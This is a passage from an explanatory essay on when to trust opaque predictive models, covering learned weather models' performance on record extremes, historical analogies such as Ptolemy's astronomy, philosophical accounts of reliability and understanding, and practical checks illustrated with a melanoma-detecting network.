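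The Dubai study also found errors that a lack of extreme examples can't fully explain. FuXi, another learned model, predicted 44 millimetres one day ahead, more than the previous maximum, but only about 25 five days ahead. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms elsewhere that brought over 90, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. The researchers attribute part of the error to smoothing. A network that predicts a heavy downpour slightly too far east is penalised both for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly predicted, so training favours a weaker, more spread-out forecast.

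### The dispute over record temperatures

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at every place and time in 2020 where heat, cold or wind exceeded the training record for that location and month. The learned models GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors on average than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, which is physics-based. But when records were broken, the physics-based forecast was more accurate than both of them, and than a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the learned models systematically fail to extrapolate.

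Wessel and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair. Developers often train models that give a single forecast to minimise the average squared error, which rewards caution. (Pangu-Weather's developers used the average absolute error, which has a similar effect.) Suppose that temperatures at some place typically differ from normal by 3°, and that a physics-based forecast has independent errors of about 1.5°. The way to minimise the squared error is to multiply the predicted difference from normal by

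3² / (3² + 1.5²) = 0.8

This reduces the typical error from 1.5° to 1.3°. But the cautious forecast is on average 2° too cool on days 10° above normal, and 3° too cool on days 15° above normal. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, much as in Zhang and colleagues' results, even though the example involves no failure to extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by also comparing the models on just the cases in which both GraphCast and the physics-based model had predicted a record. The physics-based model still did better. Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models that give probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

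The result depends partly on which data are used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analyses, which developers had also used to fine-tune both learned models. When they used ERA5 instead, most of the advantage disappeared, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at predicting records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was better again, by 10 to 19 per cent depending on the time of day. The study covers only temperature in one year, and they accept that learned models may still be limited in their ability to extrapolate. A record temperature in London may also be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, so a network could predict many local records by translocation, which means applying what it learned from one place to another.

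### Physics that the training did not ask for

Some learned models reproduce relationships that their training did not directly reward. The network behind WeatherNext 2 was scored on each variable at each place separately, so it got no direct credit for combining wind and pressure correctly. Chalumeau and colleagues nevertheless found that, after accounting for its winds being too weak overall, its cyclones had the same relationship between strongest wind and lowest pressure as ECMWF's analyses. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hakim and Masanam in which learned models predicted how the atmosphere would respond to small, local disturbances unlike anything in the training data.

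The weak winds may come from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on atmospheric analyses and a dedicated cyclone database. Its developers report that it predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model, despite using much coarser data. If independent tests confirm this, better training data will have corrected much of the error without any new physics.

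In other respects, learned weather models behave unlike the atmosphere. In a conventional model, a tiny disturbance can grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because errors grow fastest in the smallest motions and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models lack this effect, and that tiny disturbances grow much more slowly in them. They also trained a network to work backwards from today's weather, and its results were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Working backwards should be practically impossible, because mixing in the atmosphere is practically irreversible.

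The researchers attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They argue that a network learns how these motions affect the large-scale weather without picking up their rapidly growing errors. They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When they trained a network on all the variables at the shortest time step, it reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days, though the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so errors have more chances to build up.

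In these experiments, adding the missing data made the mechanism more realistic but the forecasts worse. The learned models seem to be accurate partly because they leave out some of the atmosphere's real behaviour.

### Fitted parts in physics-based models

Conventional weather models contain fitted parts too. Many clouds and eddies are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent their combined effect with simplified formulas and calibrate the constants. Each constant can combine several effects, like the roughness constant in Manning's formula, and its value may not suit conditions unlike those it was calibrated on.

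Forecasters often add a statistical correction as well. Wessel and colleagues fitted a common one to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to those from 2022. It improved the overall score of temperature forecasts three days ahead by 14 per cent. But while the uncorrected ensemble predicted about a third fewer heat records than occurred, the corrected one predicted almost 40 per cent too many. The correction assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve, which worked well enough on ordinary days but made extreme heat seem too likely.

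The simulations that Masters and colleagues used to judge the co-folding models also rely on fitted constants for the forces between atoms. Those constants matter much more for an intermediate result, such as the 42 per cent chance that ATP stays in the glycine site, than for the pocket full of phenylalanine, where there is no room for ATP.

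## How far does the history bear on trusting an opaque model?

People who distrust opaque networks often bring up Ptolemy. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion piece, warns brain researchers that artificial intelligence offers them the bargain astronomers lived with for a thousand years: good predictions and no understanding. Some of its history is wrong. It has astronomers stacking up epicycles, and accuracy barely improving when Newton's theory took over. In fact the standard tables used one epicycle for each outer planet, and Kepler's tables had made predictions for Mars far more accurate sixty years before the *Principia*. The argument survives these corrections, though. In outline, it runs:

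1. Accurate models have often been wrong about the mechanism.
2. Such models have failed in new conditions.
3. Deep networks are accurate, but nobody knows how their calculations relate to the mechanism.
4. So we should not trust their accuracy in new conditions.

### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 holds if "often" just means "many times". Ptolemy's model of Mars and Sommerfeld's model of the atom show that accuracy doesn't guarantee a true mechanism. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) adds the example of ancient optics, including Ptolemy's work on how light bends when it enters water or glass. He thought that we see by rays that leave the eye. If "often" means that most accurate models have a false mechanism, nobody knows whether the premise is true, because nobody has made the count that the base-rate objection calls for.

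Premise 2 is true of some models and false of others. Galileo's beam formula failed for hollow beams, but Fresnel's equations still work, and so does much of Ptolemy's optics. Ptolemy wrongly thought that rays leave the eye, but light follows the same path in either direction, so this mistake didn't affect his predictions of where a ray would go. Knowing the right cause didn't guarantee accurate predictions either. Newton identified the right force for the tides, but the theory his followers built on it predicted a spring tide at Liverpool a tenth of the real size. The fitted formulas failed when new conditions changed something that had previously stayed the same, such as the shape of the beam. Some of Ptolemy's worst errors, such as those in the Moon's apparent width, were in his model from the start and didn't depend on new conditions.

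Premise 3 is too strong for some small networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a transformer that learned to add two whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. It was trained on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon gave the right answer for nearly all of those pairs but still did badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. Researchers who analysed a similar network found that it added by combining rotations, much like adding hours on a clock face. That method works for every pair, so anyone who knows the network uses it has good reason to expect correct answers on pairs nobody has tested.

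Nobody has an account like that for a large scientific network. It may predict well because it captures causes, because it relies on a correlation that happens to be stable, or by accident. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that these possibilities may look identical when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that accuracy in old conditions is, on its own, weak evidence of accuracy in new ones. The three formulas that agreed between 0 and 0.5 already showed that without any history. The same is true of transparent models with fitted constants, including conventional weather models. It also isn't a reason to use a different model, because a forecaster has to use something, and a network that does worse on record heat than on ordinary days may still give the best forecast available for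 both. The argument is a reason to test a network before relying on it in new conditions, but not a reason to reject it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Astronomers could check every step of Ptolemy's geometry for 1,400 years, but this did not reveal that his model was false. They needed a telescope to see the phases of Venus. Being able to follow the geometry did help them know what to look for, because they could work out that Venus would never look more than half lit if Ptolemy was right. People who use an opaque network have much less to guide them in choosing a test.

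Many users of Ptolemy's tables understood the model behind them no better than users of an opaque model do, since they looked up numbers and ignored the geometry. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* draws on a distinction between models that are opaque and models that people choose to treat as black boxes because the details don't matter for their purpose. A clerk using the *Handy Tables* could have learned the geometry by reading the *Almagest*, but nobody has written an equivalent book for a large network.

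Another difference is that a network offers no causal explanation that could turn out to be false, so it resembles a tide table more than the *Almagest*. Shalyt and colleagues argue that this is a weakness, because a theory in crisis can give way to a better one, whereas a black box can only be optimised again. This matters to physicists who want a new theory, but much less to someone who wants to know whether it will rain, since he has no attachment to the network's inner workings that would make him slow to replace it.

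Even when a model comes with no explanation, people may supply a false one afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the journalists' model predicted the scores well but explained them falsely, as Ptolemy's model did with the motion of Mars.

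Modern developers can also run far more tests. Tycho made his 301 comparisons of longitude over 37 years, while a hospital's neural network can be run on tens of thousands of past patients in an afternoon. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases picked at random, its error rate on cases of that kind is very probably below 1 in 1,000, since a network with that error rate would get all 3,000 right only 5 per cent of the time. But this calculation covers only cases picked in the same way, so testing three million more from the same hospital would not extend it to another hospital.

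When a network goes wrong, its developers may be able to retrain it in weeks, whereas astronomers had to wait decades for the *Rudolphine Tables*. But the retrained version does not yet have the old version's track record. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses a related problem for doctors, update opacity, in which users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

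The historical cases are also a biased sample. Ptolemy and Galileo appear in the histories because later scientists found that they were wrong. A formula with bad physics is still in use, and missing from the histories, if nobody has applied it under conditions that would expose the error. The network studies have a similar bias, because researchers who want to understand failures choose tests that are likely to produce them. So we can't use either group of cases to estimate how often an accurate model fails under new conditions.

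Networks are riskier than the old formulas because their errors can appear all at once. The error in Galileo's calibrated formula for the strength of a beam can grow gradually. If a carpenter cuts a square hole lengthwise through the middle of a square beam, the formula's prediction is 4 per cent too low when the hole is a fifth as wide as the beam, 20 per cent too low at half the width, and 39 per cent too low at four fifths. Someone who tested a few small holes would notice the error growing before it became large. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* reports an experiment in which Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a network to repeat the number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Odd numbers lie between even ones, but in binary every even number ends in 0, so a network trained on even numbers in binary would have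 had no examples ending in 1.

### A neural network for Kepler's problem

The same paper tries out its story of the emperor Rudolf's mechanical network on a computer. The data are twelve oppositions of Mars and ten other sets of positions from Kepler's time. One version of the network takes a date and learns two curves, one for the planet's longitude and one for its latitude. The other version has Kepler's assumptions built in: Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, it sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and we observe it from a moving Earth. Training only has to find the numbers that describe the orbit. It found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the true 0.093, and a period of 687.05 days, about 0.07 days too long.

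Both versions fit the recorded dates fairly well. The paper also credits the first version with capturing the planet's backward loops, but it is hard to see how it could have, since a loop lasts a couple of months and the oppositions are about two years apart. The first version's predictions for later dates would be even worse. Its curves are made of straight pieces joined end to end, so after the last join the curve continues as a straight line and Mars moves at one speed forever. The small error in the second version's period would put Mars about 2° out along its orbit after a century.

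The second version has an advantage because, as the paper concedes, its designers had it choose numbers within a family of orbits already known to be right. If they had believed in Ptolemy and built in an epicycle and an equant, training would have found good constants for those too, and the predictions would have been fairly accurate for a long time. The experiment therefore shows why two models that fit the same records can deserve very different amounts of trust, but it doesn't show that a network could have made Kepler's discovery. Rudolf's astronomers would have had reason to rely on the second version for next year's positions only if they had evidence, apart from the fit, that planets move on ellipses.

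### What could justify relying on an opaque output?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that one can have such a reason without following the model's steps. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If an espresso machine is reliable, a good cup makes it more likely that the next will be good, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works. A lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't make another good one more likely.

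They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable, and its history of successes and failures is only one of them. The other three are checking the program and comparing its results with measurements, seeing whether differently built models agree, and expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. Scientists choose a simulation's equations, so someone can check that the program solves them correctly. A trained network has no such equations to check it against, but Durán (2025) still extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*.

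The historical cases fit this view well so long as reliability belongs to a task and not to a model as a whole. Ptolemy's tables gave their users good reason to believe the longitude of Jupiter but no reason to believe the distance of the Moon. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability for a given task in this way, and adds that the reasons it supplies are defeasible, so new evidence can cancel them. The view doesn't settle whether a new case is similar enough to past ones for the record to count. Goldman's espresso machine, for example, may not make good espresso tomorrow if someone has changed the beans. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* considers the related case of a doctor who disagrees with a network, and finds that reliabilism does not yet resolve the disagreement. One difficulty with deferring to whichever has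 the better overall record is that it may still be the worse judge of this particular patient.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what we can learn about the world from a network, which is a different question from whether to believe its output. Her answer is that opacity is not the main obstacle. What limits understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares three networks that are equally opaque:

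- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having the test says little about the patient. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
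- A third judged from pictures on dating websites which of two people was gay, and was right 91 per cent of the time for men. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was partly responding to grooming and to how people pose for such pictures.

Sullivan argues that opacity cannot explain why we learn more from the first model than from the third, since all three are equally opaque. Crook and Kästner argue in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that a model can be hard to understand and still help scientists understand the brain. Ptolemy's astronomy also supports Sullivan, because people could understand it and it still misled them about what moves. But opacity does make link uncertainty harder to reduce. The developers of Deep Patient had to guess why it failed on diabetes, whereas they could have searched a list of rules for the reason.

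The philosopher Eamon Duede avoids the problem by limiting what opaque outputs are used for. He holds that they can guide discovery without any justification of their own, provided that scientists then establish the result by other means. His best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones, so they trained a network to predict one of the algebraic properties, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, well above chance. They found that three of the geometric quantities contributed most to the predictions and guessed a formula from them. Counterexamples disproved the first guess, so they revised it and proved the new version, with a proof that does not depend on the network being reliable.

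Kepler reached the ellipse in a similar way. A false belief about a magnetic Sun helped him choose a curve that observations later confirmed. Duede's solution works when people can check a result independently before acting on it. Mathematicians can prove a theorem before relying on it, but nobody can confirm a forecast of tomorrow's storm before deciding whether to evacuate.

Rudin would keep opaque models out of decisions such as bail and parole, though she accepts them as tools for exploring data. She rejects the usual assumption that they are more accurate, writing that complicated and simple models often do equally well when the data are a table of meaningful facts. A model with three rules, for example, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS using only age and past crimes. Simple models also make mistakes easier to find. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person, so if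 typists get 1 per cent of them wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain an error. It also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see that omission at once if the formula were public. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models made it easier to find faults in the data, which led to much larger gains.

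This is a strong case where Rudin's condition holds, but no one has a three-rule model that forecasts cyclones. The history also shows a limit of interpretability. Rudin's three rules are a fitted pattern, like the sailors' port rule, and a change in policing could make them less accurate as easily as it could COMPAS. A reader can see what the rules leave out, but can't tell whether those omissions will matter next year.

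### Checks drawn from the failures

These positions all depend, somewhere, on evidence that goes beyond an ordinary test score. The historical failures suggest where to look for it.

One check is to make the model predict something it was not fitted to. Anyone who had compared Ptolemy's lunar distances with the Moon's apparent width would have found the fault immediately, and Kepler found the fault in his vicarious hypothesis by testing its distances. Researchers have tested networks in the same way, by asking for the force on a planet or checking whether wind and pressure balance inside a forecast storm. A failure shows that something in the model is wrong, but the model may still be useful for other predictions. Kepler's hypothesis still gave excellent directions, and he kept using it for them. A model can also pass the check when its explanation is false. Ptolemy's model correctly implied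 that Mars looks brightest in the middle of its backward motion, although Mars does not move on an epicycle.

The obvious precaution is to test beyond the old range. Testing a hollow beam would have shown that Galileo's formula was wrong, and a loading test on a single 100-foot girder might have exposed the sideways buckling that brought down the Dee Bridge. Developers can do something similar by withholding a whole group of cases for testing, such as every strong storm, instead of a random sample. But it is hard to know which properties define the range. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was well within the range of earlier bridges if judged by length alone.

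It also helps to compare rival models that have done equally well and look for cases where they disagree. On 10 August 1593 the Alfonsine and Prutenic tables gave positions for Mars that were 9°26′ apart, so an astronomer could have known without observing the planet that at least one was wrong by 4°43′ or more. Developers can easily make the same comparison with networks by training several and searching for inputs on which they differ. Overall accuracy hides such differences, since two programs that each make correct predictions for 65 per cent of people could disagree about as many as 70 per cent of them. This check cannot find errors that the rivals share. Both sets of tables misplaced the Earth's orbit in much the same way, and networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors caused by gaps in that data.

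A single error is weak evidence, but a pattern in the errors suggests that something is missing from the model. Philips and Flamsteed could correct London's almanacs because the errors rose and fell with the Moon's phase, and Kepler learned something about the shape of the orbit from the pattern in his 8 arcminutes of error. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) credits Tycho's observations with making such persistent discrepancies available for study. But a pattern smaller than the measurement errors stays hidden, which is why Ptolemy could not see the one Kepler found. The errors also have to be sorted by a relevant variable, and Flamsteed would have found no pattern if he had sorted his by day of the week.

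The last precaution is to keep measuring after the model is in use. Ptolemy's figure for the movement of the equinox was too small by more than a quarter, and regular comparison with the stars would have shown the error growing long before it reached several degrees. Monitoring works when a model gets worse gradually, but it gives little warning of a sudden failure such as the Dee Bridge collapse.

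### Reading moles with a network

The melanoma network that Sullivan discusses is an example of what these checks can support. Its developers reported that it classified photographs of moles better than dermatologists did, but they trained it mainly on white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones.

An overall score could easily have hidden that. Suppose 95 per cent of the test photographs show white skin, and the network gets 5 per cent of those wrong but 40 per cent of the others. Its total error rate is only 6.75 per cent. Sorting the errors by skin tone reveals the problem, as long as the test set contains enough photographs of dark skin.

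Comparing rival models could expose a different fault. If doctors tend to photograph suspicious moles beside a ruler, a network might learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Developers could train a second network on pictures cropped to the mole and examine the cases where the two disagree. They could also test whether the network's internal numbers predict something it was never trained on, such as tumour depth, which a pathologist can measure. A successful prediction would strengthen Sullivan's link between the model and the disease.

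If the network does well on these tests, a clinic could reasonably use it as a second opinion for patients who are like those in the test set and are photographed in the same way. A doctor would still examine them, and a biopsy would settle the doubtful cases. The clinic could also use the network to decide which patients to see first. Dermatologists could study the moles it flags for visual signs they had missed. Duede has this use in mind, since the dermatologists would confirm any new sign independently.

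The same evidence does not support using the network on dark skin until someone has retrained and tested it for that use. Nor does it support offering the network to the public as a phone app, even if the photographs were just as good, because a flagged mole would be much less likely to be cancerous. If the network detects 90 per cent of melanomas and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless moles, 69 per cent of the moles it flags will be cancerous in a specialist clinic where one mole in five is a melanoma. Among members of the public, the figure will be under 1 per cent if one mole in a thousand is a melanoma.

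The riskiest use would be to let patients go home without seeing a doctor because the network found nothing. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole that nobody suspects, so the clinic would learn about the false alarms but few of the missed cancers. Its records could then make the network look excellent for years. To find the missed cancers, the clinic would have to follow up some of the patients the network had cleared.
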